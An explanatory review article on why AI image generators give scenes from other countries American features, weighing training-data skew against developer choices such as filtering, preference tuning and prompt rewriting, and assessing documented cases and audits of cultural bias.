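# Why AI Image Generators Make Scenes from Other Countries Look American: Training Data and Developer Choices

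## What does it mean for a generated image to be Americanised, and what could cause it?

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Prompts leave most of the picture open. If someone types "a festival", the generator has to fill in the country, the season, the food on the stalls and the clothes of the crowd. Researchers call this an underspecified prompt. A generator's default is what it draws when the prompt leaves a detail open, and defaults often look like the United States. An Americanised depiction is a generated image that gives a scene from another country, or from no particular country, features specific to the United States.

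People usually blame either the training data, because the captioned web pictures that models learn from over-represent the United States, or the developers, because they decide which pictures to keep, what counts as a good image and how a user's prompt is processed before it reaches the model. To weigh these explanations, it helps to know where in the system an American flag could get into a picture of a festival in another country.

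### From "a festival" to a picture

Most of the decisions that shape a generated image of a festival come before anyone types the word "festival". Developers start with pictures from the web, each paired with text. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces this process for LAION, the public collection behind the earliest versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION's makers took 5.86 billion image links from an archive of the web, along with the descriptions that web pages attach to their images. Newer captions often come from another AI model. For *Lens* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote a long English caption for each of about 800 million training images.

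Filtering then removes most of the material. *Mage-Flow* (2026) began with roughly 10 billion image–text pairs and kept about 1.3 billion. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists eight filters for the first round of training alone, including checks for corrupt files, duplicates and captions that do not fit the picture. A later filter selects for visual appeal. Such filters often use an aesthetic predictor, a model that scores how attractive an image is. Its scores reflect the taste of particular people, who for LAION's predictor were mostly English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

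During training, the software adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to remove it using the captions as a guide. After enough training, the model can start from pure noise and produce a picture that fits a prompt. The word "festival" in a prompt then steers the result towards whatever the festival pictures left in the training data tend to share.

Preference tuning is further training that pushes the model towards images people like better. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a scoring model on about 5 million votes comparing pairs of images. They had the generator make 24 attempts at each practice prompt, then reinforced the better ones, judged by the scores and by checks on whether the image matched the request. An automatic filter kept only practice prompts that were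 detailed, in fluent English, and not heavily reliant on little-known names. A prompt that relied on the name of a local festival few outsiders have heard of would fail. The prompt "a festival" would almost certainly fail too, because it is too short.

In many commercial systems, a language model expands or alters the user's prompt before passing it to the image model. Users typically cannot switch off this step, called prompt rewriting. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected thousands of prompts before and after rewriting. Google's Imagen 4 turned "a couple" into a paragraph about a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset, he in a linen shirt and khaki shorts, she in a white sundress. If "a festival" is rewritten in the same way, the language model has already chosen which festival to show before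 the image model receives the prompt.

The text encoder turns the final wording into numbers that guide the image. In Qwen-Image-2.0, the encoder is a separate model that the developers trained earlier and leave unchanged, so it presumably brings associations from its own training data. The generator then starts from random noise and removes it over about forty steps, and a decoder converts the result into pixels. Different starting noise produces a different picture of the festival, but every picture draws on the same learned associations.

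### Defaults, persistence and stereotypes

The mildest form of Americanisation is the American default, where the prompt names no country and the model generates an American scene. In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), a study with South Asian participants, the prompt "A photo of a house of worship" produced Christian, American-looking churches. Participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025) found that "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American-style bacon and eggs. This isn't obviously an error, because a picture of breakfast has to show some particular food. Some of those participants accepted that a model needs a default, but not that it should always be a Western one.

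American features are harder to excuse when the user has named another country, because the prompt then specifies where the scene is set. The closest case in *AI's Regimes of Representation* is a group of images for prompts such as "People celebrating Holi" and "Children eating street food in Varanasi", in which white, Western figures stayed at the centre. However, the paper's description does not link those figures to the United States in particular.

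Stereotyping is a different fault from Americanisation, because it marks a place as foreign through a few clichés, such as traditional dress in an everyday setting. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked two commercial models for images of people of 206 nationalities doing ordinary activities, and 28.4% of the images showed traditional attire, some of it impractical for the activity. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, found that an early version of Stable Diffusion tended to draw Indian cars as old and dilapidated, although the real photographs of Indian cars in its training data varied widely.

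An image that avoids looking American can still stereotype the country it shows. When Urman and colleagues submitted "a lawyer in Finland", in Finnish, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 rewrote the prompt to put the lawyer in front of snow-dusted buildings with a Finnish flag motif. That scene isn't American, but it relies on clichés about Finland. Their analysis also separates flattening, in which a country gets the same few words whatever the topic, from stereotyping, in which those words are also clichés. For the Swiss and Nordic settings, at least one of ten distinctive words (such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet") appeared in 77 to 96% of the rewritten prompts, including prompts about politics and advertising. The United States gets clichés too, and its distinctive words in DALL-E 3 included "eagle", "picket" and "baseball". A picket fence in a picture of an American suburb may be a stereotype,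 but it doesn't make the picture Americanised, because the user asked for an American scene.

### American, Western and English-speaking

Many studies measure something broader than Americanisation. A festival stage with an American flag is a clear case, but much of what people report as American is only identifiably Western, and some of it only reflects the use of English. For example, a breakfast of bacon and eggs could be Canadian or British, and a white person at a Holi celebration could be German.

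The distinction makes a difference to the results. Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, showed 540 people in 27 countries generated images of ten common things, festivals among them. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each image reflected their own surroundings, and a country's average is its geographical representativeness score. For prompts that named no country, some of the scores were:

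| Country | Score |
|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 |
| India | 3.24 |
| Canada | 2.82 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 |
| Average of all 27 countries | 2.39 |
| Australia | 2.26 |
| New Zealand | 2.23 |

Australians and New Zealanders recognised no more of the default than the average participant did, so it doesn't seem to be simply English-speaking. It doesn't seem to be simply Western either, because there was no statistically significant difference between the scores of rich Western countries and the rest, and, more tellingly, India came second. The exact ranking deserves caution because the models in this study (DALL-E 2 and an early Stable Diffusion) are old and the panel included few poor countries, but the gap between the United States and Australia is well outside the margins of error.

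Other study designs cannot distinguish American images from Western ones more generally. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) compared images from prompts that named no country with images for China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. The American images were the closest match, but the United States was the only Western country included, so Canadian or German images might have matched just as well.

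Urman and colleagues measured how much a rewritten prompt differed from the no-country version when the user named a country. Naming the United States made the least difference in all three systems they tested. But the no-country prompts were in English, while the prompt for Italy, for example, was in Italian, so language and country changed together. Australia, India and the United Kingdom also had English prompts, and the United States was still closer to the no-country version than any of them. This is decent evidence that the default is more specific than "English-speaking".

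### What each explanation predicts

Training-data skew is the uneven share of countries, languages and subjects among the captioned images a model learns from. If skew is the cause, the countries most common in the data should also be most common in the output, and models trained on similar data should produce similar results. The proportions need not match, because a generator tends to produce typical pictures. A country with the largest share of the festival photographs could end up with nearly all of the generated festivals. In the 2026 caption study, Basu and colleagues found real images 2.7 times as diverse as generated ones on their measure, even when the prompt named the country. A test for skew should therefore compare the order of countries more than the exact percentages.

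The same study found that three widely used English-language collections share 12 of their 15 most frequent countries, with the United States at the top, so models trained on any of them should have similar defaults. The five open models in *Exposing Blindspots* did, with negligible differences between them. The closest thing to a direct measurement of how training data affects a model's defaults concerns gender. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) counted how often men and women appear in images whose captions contain particular categories of words. A simple linear fit on those counts predicted 60 to 70% of the gender bias in models trained on the collection. It is not known whether the same is true of countries, and this is harder to test because about 55% of the captions that Basu and colleagues sampled from LAION's English portion name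 no place, rising to 83% for kitchens. The pictures with those captions may influence the default most, but counting captions can't show where they come from.

If developers' choices are the cause, models from different developers should differ even when their training data is similar, and a single model's output should change when only a filter or an instruction is altered. Commercial models do differ in some defaults. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that requests for "a person" or "someone" mostly produced women in Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and men in OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. This finding is about gender, so it is suggestive at best about how models depict countries. Outsiders also cannot compare the two companies' training data, so different data could explain the result just as well as different choices.

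Urman and colleagues isolated the effect of prompt rewriting by giving original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that have no rewriting step of their own. The training data and settings stayed the same, but the images from rewritten prompts differed more from those generated when no country was named. They showed kangaroos for Australia, for example, and cobblestones for Britain. Rewriting alone can therefore change a scene, but because it mostly added clichés, the experiment is stronger evidence about stereotyped depictions than about Americanised ones.

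The two explanations overlap because developers choose and filter the training data. LAION's makers produced their "aesthetic" subset by keeping only images with English captions and a high enough score from the predictor, which cut 5.86 billion pairs to about 1.2 billion. The decision to keep only English captions can by itself shift the geography a great deal. South America accounts for 26.4% of the places named in LAION's Spanish captions, but 1.8% of those named in its English ones.

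Developers face the same ambiguity when they try to fix bad images. The Qwen Team sort their model's failures by apparent cause. They add training data if the model lacks the knowledge, adjust the rewards if the tuning went wrong, and change the prompt rewriter if the model could have drawn the scene from a better prompt. An image of a Lagos festival that looks American could plausibly fit any of these categories. If developers put it in the first, their decision changes the training data for the next version.

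Separating what the web contained from what anyone did with it afterwards is more workable, but it requires access that outsiders are losing. Stability AI named LAION as the source for early Stable Diffusion. Taylor and colleagues point out that the company disclosed little more than "a wide variety of data" for its 2024 model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Rewritten prompts are also becoming harder to get. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's image generator in their audit, but around March 2026 the company's interface began returning an empty string instead of the rewritten prompt.

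## Which cases have been documented?

Most documented cases come from people who entered a prompt, noticed something out of place in the image and published what they saw, because outsiders can rarely see a commercial generator's training data or its rewritten prompts. These reports need careful reading because observers often wrote "Western" where a reader might remember "American", and because in one well-known case the prompt had asked for the detail that people objected to.

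### Churches, grocery stores and breakfasts

The best-known examples of American-looking defaults come from two studies in which people judged images of their own cultures. Rida Qadri and three colleagues at Google Research published the earlier one, *AI's Regimes of Representation*, in June 2023. They recruited 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well and held two rounds of focus groups. Between the rounds, participants suggested prompts, which the researchers worked into a set of 120. The researchers ran each prompt through two image generators, chosen at random from four, and kept the first two pictures from each.

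Two Google models, Imagen and Parti, produced the pictures for the prompt "A photo of a house of worship". The researchers call the churches "American-looking" in the main text but "Western-looking" in the caption. They don't name a feature in either place, such as a white timber steeple, that would identify the churches as American rather than more broadly Western. "American" seems to be the researchers' own word, since they don't attribute it to any participant.

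The prompt "Toddler in marketplace" produced several images of white toddlers in what the researchers call stereotypically Western grocery stores, though nobody called the stores American. When prompts named Pakistani cities, one participant complained that the images showed only "old school open markets" and left out the upscale shopping areas that those cities also have. Naming a South Asian place could therefore introduce a stereotype, but it did not reliably remove the Western default. White figures were still central in images for "People eating street food in Lahore", as they were for the Varanasi and Holi prompts.

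These findings provide little evidence about frequency. Participants saw four pictures per prompt, which Qadri's team warn is too few to show how often a model produces a particular result. The team also didn't vary the wording of prompts systematically, so they could not tell which words led to the churches.

The breakfast case comes from *Back to the Communities*, for which Sarah Kiden, Oriane Peter and colleagues at three British universities held online workshops in March and April 2025 with 34 people from more than a dozen countries. Groups generated pictures in Gemini, Google's AI app, which the researchers chose because it didn't require a subscription. In these sessions, Gemini produced North American-style bacon and eggs for "standard breakfast". The paper gives no figure for how often this happened, and the word "standard" may have steered the model towards a hotel breakfast.

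Participants also needed several attempts to get a north-east Indian breakfast instead of the default. The paper gives another example, canjeero, a Somali flatbread that a model may confuse with chapati or Ethiopian injera. This mistake differs from the bacon and eggs because the model substitutes Indian or Ethiopian food rather than American food.

### School buses and festivals

American details are more telling when the prompt names another country, as every prompt did in the last part of *Back to the Communities*. The researchers used Gemini to generate 312 images, three for each of 13 prompts in each of eight countries: Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. The prompts covered fairly ordinary subjects, including a typical school, popular transportation and a birthday party. Team members judged the images of their own country, with two or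 three outside evaluators from the same culture.

Some of the images showed US school buses in other countries. This is the clearest published example of a generator Americanising a named country, because the bus is recognisable and the researchers themselves call it American. They mention it only in passing, and don't say which countries had the buses, how many images showed them or which prompt produced them, although the school and transportation prompts are the obvious candidates.

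The Mexican, Swiss and Irish groups all attributed what they saw to "Americanisation", but they seem to have meant something broader than American objects. The Mexican evaluators complained about colourful decorations that are not part of everyday Mexican life but are associated with the Day of the Dead, a holiday in late October and early November. They blamed *Coco*, a 2017 film by the American studio Pixar. On this account, the images show Mexican decorations but reflect an American idea that Mexico always looks like that. Such images are stereotypes with a possible American source, which is a different problem from putting a US school bus in Mexico.

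Gemini's images for "a birthday party in Ireland" similarly showed leprechaun hats, shamrocks, Irish flags and a lot of green and gold. One evaluator thought Gemini had "interpreted it as having an Irish-themed birthday party". The researchers describe such images as an Americanised version of St Patrick's Day. That is a reasonable guess, since people in Ireland have little reason to hold an Irish-themed party. But people in Britain and Australia hold such parties too, and nobody traced the hats to American photographs.

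None of the 13 prompts named the Day of the Dead or St Patrick's Day. The evidence shows festival imagery appearing in other scenes, but it doesn't show what Gemini would have drawn if asked for either festival by name.

South Korean evaluators similarly complained that many of their images looked more like Korean television dramas than real life in Korea. Since those dramas are Korean productions, it seems that popular entertainment can fill a country's images with clichés whether or not Americans made it. A film-like look is therefore weaker evidence of American influence.

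The evaluation also has some problems. The researchers noticed that Gemini gave unusually similar answers to similar prompts within a short time, and suspected that the app was reusing earlier work. If so, three images of the same scene may provide little more evidence than one. The small groups of evaluators also missed errors. Some images of Switzerland included Bavarian lederhosen, but only the Swiss German evaluator objected, while the French-speaking Swiss rated the same images as coherent.

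Well-documented cases involving other festivals are rare. In August 2023, a user of Adobe's support forum posted *Northern hemisphere seasonality biased*, a complaint that the company's software tended to add snow to Christmas scenes in Australia, where December is summer. The post includes no prompt or picture. The user blamed a northern-hemisphere bias and did not mention the United States, and snow fits a German or Canadian Christmas at least as well as a Californian one.

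*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) is a more systematic test of models including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1. Prompts about weddings, holidays and funerals mostly produced Western settings, in some cases 100% of the time. The paper also compared the generators with an image search engine, which showed Asian and Middle Eastern locations more often for prompts about places. This suggests that the generators offered less variety than the web does, although search engines also select and rank what they show. This paper's category is also "Western", so a French wedding and an American one would count the same.

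Qadri's participants found mistakes with no American element in images of festivals. Images for "Bangladeshi Language Day", which commemorates the Bengali language, contained Hindi text. A prompt for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali produced an upper-caste celebration, although Dalits are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy. Rajwadi Holi, a regional version of the spring festival, did not appear.

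There doesn't seem to be a comparable published case for Halloween or Lunar New Year. Halloween would be a difficult test because American customs have spread so widely that a street full of carved pumpkins in Dublin or Tokyo might be accurate. When a prompt names no country, the DALL-E 2 examples in Basu and colleagues' paper often contain American artefacts.

### The American smile

In early 2023, a Reddit user posted 18 pictures of historical soldiers and warriors taking selfies, made with the commercial image generator Midjourney. They included samurai, ancient Egyptians, Aztecs, Spanish conquistadors and French soldiers of the First World War, all smiling broadly at the camera. According to KMWorld's *When AI's eyes are smiling*, some Reddit users found the pictures touching, but another replied, "It doesn't 'humanize' them. It Americanizes them." KMWorld dates the post to April 2023,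 but an essay about it came out on 26 March, so it must be slightly older.

Jenka Gurfinkel's essay *AI and the American Smile* (2023) discussed AI-generated pictures of people from other cultures. Gurfinkel, a designer who moved to the United States from the former Soviet Union, thought the pictures looked as if 21st-century Americans had dressed up as the other peoples of the world. She argued that how people smile depends on their culture, and that American-influenced image sources had led the model to give everyone the same expression.

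She drew on two cross-cultural studies. For a 2006 dissertation, Maria Arapova of Lomonosov Moscow State University asked 130 students from the United States, Europe and Russia what they would do after making eye contact with a stranger in public. Among the Americans and Europeans, 90% chose an answer that included smiling, compared with 15% of the Russians. In 2015 Kuba Krys of the Polish Academy of Sciences and his colleagues studied how more than 5,000 people in 44 cultures reacted to photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces. People from cultures that rely less on things like rules and traditions to avoid uncertainty were more likely to think a smiling face looked unintelligent. People in countries with more government corruption were more likely to think it looked dishonest.

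This is good evidence that a smile means different things in different places, but much weaker evidence that the Midjourney smile is specifically American, because Arapova's European students answered like the American ones. Krys's participants were also judging strangers' faces, which is quite different from deciding how to pose for a photograph. To argue that the smile is American, Gurfinkel relies more on history, including a theory that American cheerfulness grew out of an 18th-century change in attitudes to emotion, and a 1943 Texas newspaper article that advised readers to say "cheese". She also cites an experiment that linked broad smiles to lying, but it has no obvious bearing on nationality.

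Her other evidence is a set of real photographs. She contrasts Midjourney's smiling Native American warriors with unsmiling portraits from the 19th century. This comparison is a bit unfair because a formal portrait from 1865 is a different kind of picture from a selfie, and Gurfinkel acknowledges that the photographers brought their own outsider's view. She also compares Midjourney's Soviet soldiers with a real selfie of Eastern European soldiers from 2023, which is a closer match but only one photograph. She wonders, too, whether American naval officers in the Second World War really smiled the way Midjourney shows them. If they didn't, the model was showing people from the past with present-day habits, and the warriors' nationality may matter less than it first appears.

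Stephen Downes, in a commentary also called *AI and the American Smile*, raised a more basic objection. The prompt behind the selfies had included the words "Everyone smiling directly at the camera". Gurfinkel doesn't mention this instruction, and it undercuts much of her case, because the prompt asked for the smiles and the generator did not add them by default.

Downes also asked what a selfie by Aztec warriors ought to look like, given that no real one exists. He wrote that most selfies show people with "broad American smiles", so it is unclear why anyone would expect the model to do something else. Downes concedes more here than in his first objection. He and Gurfinkel agree that the smile is American and that it reflects the pictures the model learned from, but they disagree about whether the result is a mistake.

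The instruction explains why everybody smiled, but it may not explain why they all smiled the same way. Running the prompts again without the instruction and counting the smiles would test this. KMWorld came fairly close to that test when it asked Gemini for a selfie of Native American warriors in the mid-1800s. Gemini refused to draw an anachronistic photograph and instead proposed a scene with a mirror, where the group "smiles and laughs together". KMWorld doesn't report asking for smiles in that scene. However, it had also been asking Gemini about smiling across cultures, and the proposal was a written description, so it is better evidence about the language model than about the image generator.

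### Countries named in the prompt

The remaining cases are mostly about stereotypes, though people sometimes cite them as evidence of an American bias in image generators. In May 2024, Tama Leaver and Suzanne Srdarov of Curtin University in Australia entered 55 short prompts into Adobe Firefly, Dream Studio, DALL-E 3, Meta AI and Midjourney. They used the default settings and kept the first image or images each tool returned, about 700 in total. Leaver and Srdarov (2025) report in *Generative Imaginaries of Australia* that the images relied heavily on red dirt, Uluru, the outback and wild animals, and that the families shown were overwhelmingly white and suburban.

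The best-known picture from this study is Meta AI's response to "An Australian father", which shows a man with an iguana. In *'Australiana' images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches*, an article about the research, Leaver and Srdarov point out that iguanas are not native to Australia, but they don't call the animal American and say they can only guess at the data responsible. Iguanas live mainly in the Americas, but most species are from Latin America and the Caribbean, so the picture is poor evidence of a bias towards the United States. Meta AI may have associated Australian men with large reptiles and generated the wrong kind.

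Less eye-catching pictures could also be Americanised without it being obvious. For "an Australian's house", Meta AI produced a suburban brick house with a swimming pool and a lush lawn. The house would fit in Perth or Dallas, and it has no distinctive detail to show which country it belongs to. The picture of "an Aboriginal Australian's house" was an obvious stereotype, a grass-roofed hut on red dirt with a fire pit in front. Leaver and Srdarov repeated the two prompts in ChatGPT on 10 August 2025, shortly after the release of GPT-5, and got a red-brick family home and another hut.

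The prompt "An Australian mother" typically produced a white, blonde woman, but Firefly returned only Asian women. Since the tools were given the same words, the companies' data or their later decisions must have differed, but the images alone aren't enough to tell which.

New Zealand offers a similar contrast. The University of Waikato's *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias* describes a test of OpenAI's Sora with open-ended prompts about the country's past from the 1700s to the 1860s. Sora showed the land before colonisation as empty wilderness and Captain Cook as a calm bringer of civilisation, with Māori at the edges. The outsider's view in these images is that of European settlers, not Americans.

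In images of Hungary, the wrong details also came from elsewhere in Europe. Iványi-Bitter, Bacsi and Szakács (2025), in *Epistemic Cultural Flattening in Generative Visual AI*, tested three versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux Schnell on architecture, fine art and folk art from several countries. One prompt asked for the folk costume of Kalotaszeg, a region known for its embroidery, and others named particular paintings and buildings. People familiar with each culture rated the images from 1 to 7. The 87 Hungarian images averaged 4.22 for technical quality but only 1.92 for cultural fit.

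The researchers call one of the main faults "generic-European substitution". Buildings in Budapest turned into postcard views of no particular city, and folk patterns became more like common floral designs. American features are not among the six faults they list. They group the United States with France, Germany, Switzerland and Australia among the well-documented countries, which scored better than the less documented ones.

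The exact numbers for Hungary are doubtful. The paper gives an overall average cultural-fit score of 1.92 for the Hungarian images, but the lowest average it gives for any of the four models is 2.49, so the figures can't all be right. There were also only about three raters per culture, and they often disagreed. Their agreement scores were between 0.20 and 0.29, while researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing firm conclusions. Still, both versions of the cultural-fit score are far below the score for technical quality, so the basic finding probably holds.

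Hungary's experience is quite common. Kazakh evaluators in *Back to the Communities* found Uzbek and Russian elements in their images, South Koreans found Chinese and Japanese ones, and Qadri's Bangladeshi participants kept getting images of India. When a model has learned too little about the country in the prompt, it may produce elements of a related culture with more pictures online. Skewed training data could explain this too, but the skew would have to be more complicated than a general pull towards the United States.

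The news site Rest of World published the largest of these tests in 2023. Its journalists gave Midjourney prompts for a person, a woman, a house, a street and a plate of food in China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States, and generated 100 images for each combination, or 3,000 in total. A sombrero or similar hat appeared in 99 of the 100 images of "a Mexican person". Of the images of "an Indian person", 99 seemed to show a man, usually an old one, and 92 showed a turban or similar headwear.

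Midjourney's images of the United States were exaggerated too. All 100 images of "an American person" included a US flag, as did 84 of the 100 plates of American food. It showed American houses as gothic timber buildings that looked haunted. None of the images of people from the other five countries contained a flag. Midjourney exaggerated whichever country the prompt named. If it had been adding American features to everything, some of those images should have contained American flags.

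One possible exception was that at least two of the people in the "Indian person" images seemed to be wearing Native American-style feathered headdresses. The likely cause is the older American use of "Indian" to mean Native American. If so, the wording of the prompt brought an American association into pictures of India, but this happened in about 2% of the images.

The analysis is strong evidence of stereotyping. But every prompt in this test named a country or its capital, so the results cannot show whether Midjourney defaults to American scenes when no country is specified.

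### How strong is each case?

An anecdote here means a report of images that someone came across without a fixed procedure for collecting them. A small audit records the images generated from a planned set of prompts. In a participant study, people from the culture depicted judge the images.

| Case | Who called it American? | What it shows | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churches for "a house of worship" | The researchers, who also wrote "Western" | Probably an American default | Participant study |
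| Toddlers in grocery stores | Nobody ("Western") | Western default | Participant study |
| Bacon and eggs for "standard breakfast" | The researchers ("North American") | North American default | Participant study |
| US school buses in other countries | The researchers | Americanised depiction | Participant study |
| Day of the Dead decorations and Irish-themed birthdays | Participants and researchers | Stereotype, perhaps with an American source | Participant study |
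| Smiling warriors | A Reddit user, Gurfinkel and Downes | Unclear, because the prompt asked for smiles | Anecdote |
| Snow at Christmas in Australia | Nobody ("northern hemisphere") | Northern default | Anecdote |
| Weddings, holidays and funerals | Nobody ("Western") | Western default | Small audit |
| Australian families and houses | Nobody | Stereotype | Small audit |
| New Zealand's past | Nobody | Colonial stereotype | Small audit |
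| People, houses and food in six countries | Nobody | Stereotype | Small audit of one model |
| Hungarian heritage | Nobody ("generic European") | Loss of local detail | Participant study with about three raters |

The participant studies are the most trustworthy on whether a detail is out of place, since an outsider might not notice Bavarian clothes in an image of Switzerland, but they are poor evidence of how often such errors happen. The Midjourney analysis is better evidence of frequency because it used 100 images per prompt. It is less trustworthy on whether details are out of place because journalists and a few outside experts interpreted the images.

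All these cases are also getting old. The most recent dated pictures are from 2025, and several of the models are from 2023 or earlier. In their 2026 audit, Urman and colleagues covered newer systems but examined the systems' rewritten prompts rather than their pictures. It is unclear whether a generator released in late 2026 would still put a US school bus outside a school in another country.

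## How often do generated scenes reflect the United States when researchers measure it?

When a prompt names no country, scenes from both older and newer models usually resemble the United States more than any other country in the comparison. Naming another country removes much of this resemblance but often produces a cliché instead. The studies measure how closely images match a country, so they don't show what percentage of scenes, such as festivals or breakfasts, are recognisably American.

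### What residents of 27 countries recognised

The 2023 survey by Basu and colleagues is still the broadest to ask people whether default images look like their own country. They took the most common nouns in a large collection of captioned images and dropped universal ones such as "sky" and "sun", which left ten: city, beach, house, festival, road, dress, flag, park, wedding and kitchen.

For each country's survey, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion each generated four images of every noun. Two came from a prompt such as "high definition image of a festival", and two from a prompt such as "high definition image of a typical festival in Japan". Each participant rated 80 images without knowing which model had made each one.

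The researchers approached residents of 88 countries through two crowdsourcing sites, but got enough responses from only 27. Nigeria and Bangladesh supplied two each, and Pakistan one. Participants had to pass trick questions, such as one that showed mangoes and asked about apples. In 19 of the 27 countries, over half of the participants on average chose the most popular of the five ratings, compared with about 20% if they had answered at random.

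| Country | No country in the prompt | Country in the prompt | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.19 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 | 1.17 |
| Mexico | 2.59 | 3.83 | 1.24 |
| Finland | 2.03 | 3.62 | 1.59 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.60 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | 1.49 |
| Average of all 27 countries | 2.39 | 3.49 | 1.10 |

Japan had the largest rise. Japanese participants gave the default images an average of 1.95, where 1 means "not at all" like their surroundings. When the prompts specified a typical house or festival in Japan, the average rose by 1.60 points, about halfway to the maximum of 5. DALL-E 2's average rose from 1.97 to 3.97, and Stable Diffusion's rose from 1.94 to 3.13. DALL-E 2 could evidently draw scenes that Japanese people recognised, but it rarely did so unless the prompt named Japan. The word "typical" may explain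 some of the rise, because it appeared only in the prompts that named a country.

The United States had the smallest rise, with "in the United States" adding 0.19 points to its score overall and only 0.05 for Stable Diffusion. Americans thought images of "a house" looked about as much like their own country as images of "a typical house in the United States." This is probably the survey's best evidence for an American default, because the same people rated both sets of images. Comparisons between countries are less reliable because people in one country may give higher ratings than people in another. The American score also had room to rise, since 11 countries scored higher than the United States once the prompt named them.

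### Why did India score so highly?

India's high scores complicate the claim that generated scenes look American. India ranked first for DALL-E 2, with 3.44 against 3.24 for the United States, and second for Stable Diffusion.

Generous marking by Indian participants doesn't seem to explain this. If they gave high marks to everything, India should also have led when the prompts named a country, but six countries scored higher on DALL-E 2's images.

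Chance is a poor explanation for India's high scores on both models, but it could explain why India ranked first. Each participant saw only 20 default images from DALL-E 2, so rating a single image 5 instead of 1 would raise the average by 0.2, the size of India's lead.

A country's score had effectively no correlation with its income per head either (−0.03). Its correlation with population was stronger (0.64), though I would not put much weight on that figure. The researchers suggest that the training data may contain many images from residents of populous countries.

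The United States and India are the two most populous countries on the panel and have the two highest scores, so they probably account for much of the correlation. Japan has far more people than Canada, yet Canada came third and Japan second from last. Canada's rank fits an American default better than it fits population size, because Canadian houses and roads look a lot like American ones.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. DALL-E 2's default houses scored an average of 3.95 in the United States and Canada and 2.09 in the other countries, a much wider gap than for the ten subjects together. The country scores in the table combine festivals with the other subjects, so they can't show how American the default festival looked.

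Flags could distort the averages in the other direction. People either recognise a flag as their own or don't, and participants agreed more about flags than about any other subject. If the default flag was always American, Americans would rate it 5 and everyone else 1, which by itself would put the United States 0.4 points ahead of every other country on a ten-subject average. The actual lead over the 27-country average was 0.96 points, so flags might explain a good part of it but not all.

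Image quality also makes the ratings harder to interpret. Americans gave Stable Diffusion's default images 4.12 out of 5 for realism, compared with an average of 3.09. In countries where people rated these images as more realistic, they also tended to rate them as more like home. Familiar scenes may look more realistic, or people may mark down a distorted picture whatever it shows. Newer models produce fewer distortions, so repeating the survey with them would reduce this problem.

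### Do newer models have the same default?

*Exposing Blindspots* tested newer open models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image, but used software for this comparison instead of asking residents. The prompts covered 36 subjects, such as snacks, landmarks, brides and farmers, each in a traditional version, a modern version and a version that specified no era.

For each model, the software grouped the images by visual similarity. The researchers then compared how each country's images were spread across the groups. Two countries whose images are spread in the same way get a similarity score of 1. Images with no country specified scored 0.892 against the American ones. For comparison, China and Korea scored about the same against each other (0.888), and Kenya and Nigeria scored 0.864.

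Some of this closeness may arise because American images and images with no specified country both tend to look modern. Both leaned modern in all five models, while images of other countries showed no consistent lean. Houses, religious rituals and landmarks generally looked traditional for most countries, but often looked modern for the United States and for prompts with no country. Stereotypes of other countries can therefore make a default look more American than it is. For example, if a model draws a plain modern house by default but only traditional houses for Kenya, the default will seem closer to the United States, even if the house would fit well in Nairobi.

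Software ratings may also differ from residents' ratings. The *Exposing Blindspots* comparison used CLIP, a model that turns images and text into numbers for comparison. In 2023 Basu and colleagues tested whether CLIP could replace their human raters by checking whether it chose the same image from each pair that people had found more representative. It agreed with people 52.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That test matched images with text, whereas *Exposing Blindspots* matched images with other images, which is an easier task. The *Exposing Blindspots* result is good evidence that the images look alike, but weaker evidence that an American would recognise the default as home.

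*Exposing Blindspots* also includes side-by-side examples. In two of the models, the couples, chefs and farmers from prompts that named no country look almost identical to those from prompts that named the United States.

The models' images of India were often closest to the American images or to those with no country specified. India also scored high in the 2023 survey, which used human ratings and older models, so the agreement makes it less likely that the high score was a fluke. Neither study explains the result.

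### What replaces the American look when the prompt names a country?

The 2023 survey shows that naming a country helps, but with an average score of 3.49, many images may still be inaccurate. Three later studies named a country in every prompt, so they can't measure what models draw by default, but they do show what models draw when asked for a specific country.

*Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, on 576 activities across 16 countries. The activities ranged from greetings and games to weddings. Language models first listed details each scene might contain, such as a *sofreh*, the cloth that people in Iran spread on the floor for a meal. Another model then described the generated images, and the researchers compared the descriptions with the lists.

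Their faithfulness score is the average of three numbers. For GPT-Image-1's images of the United States and four western European countries, the calculation went roughly like this:

- The images contained 36% of the listed details, which gives 0.36.
- About 49% of the details in the images were not on the lists, which leaves 0.51.
- The score for exaggerated clichés was 0.06, which leaves 0.94.

The average was about 0.6. For the 11 Global South countries, which include China, Iran, Mexico and Nigeria, it was 0.56. The gap is modest, but it was in the same direction for all six models. The share of listed details was low partly because the lists included alternatives that wouldn't all appear in one picture.

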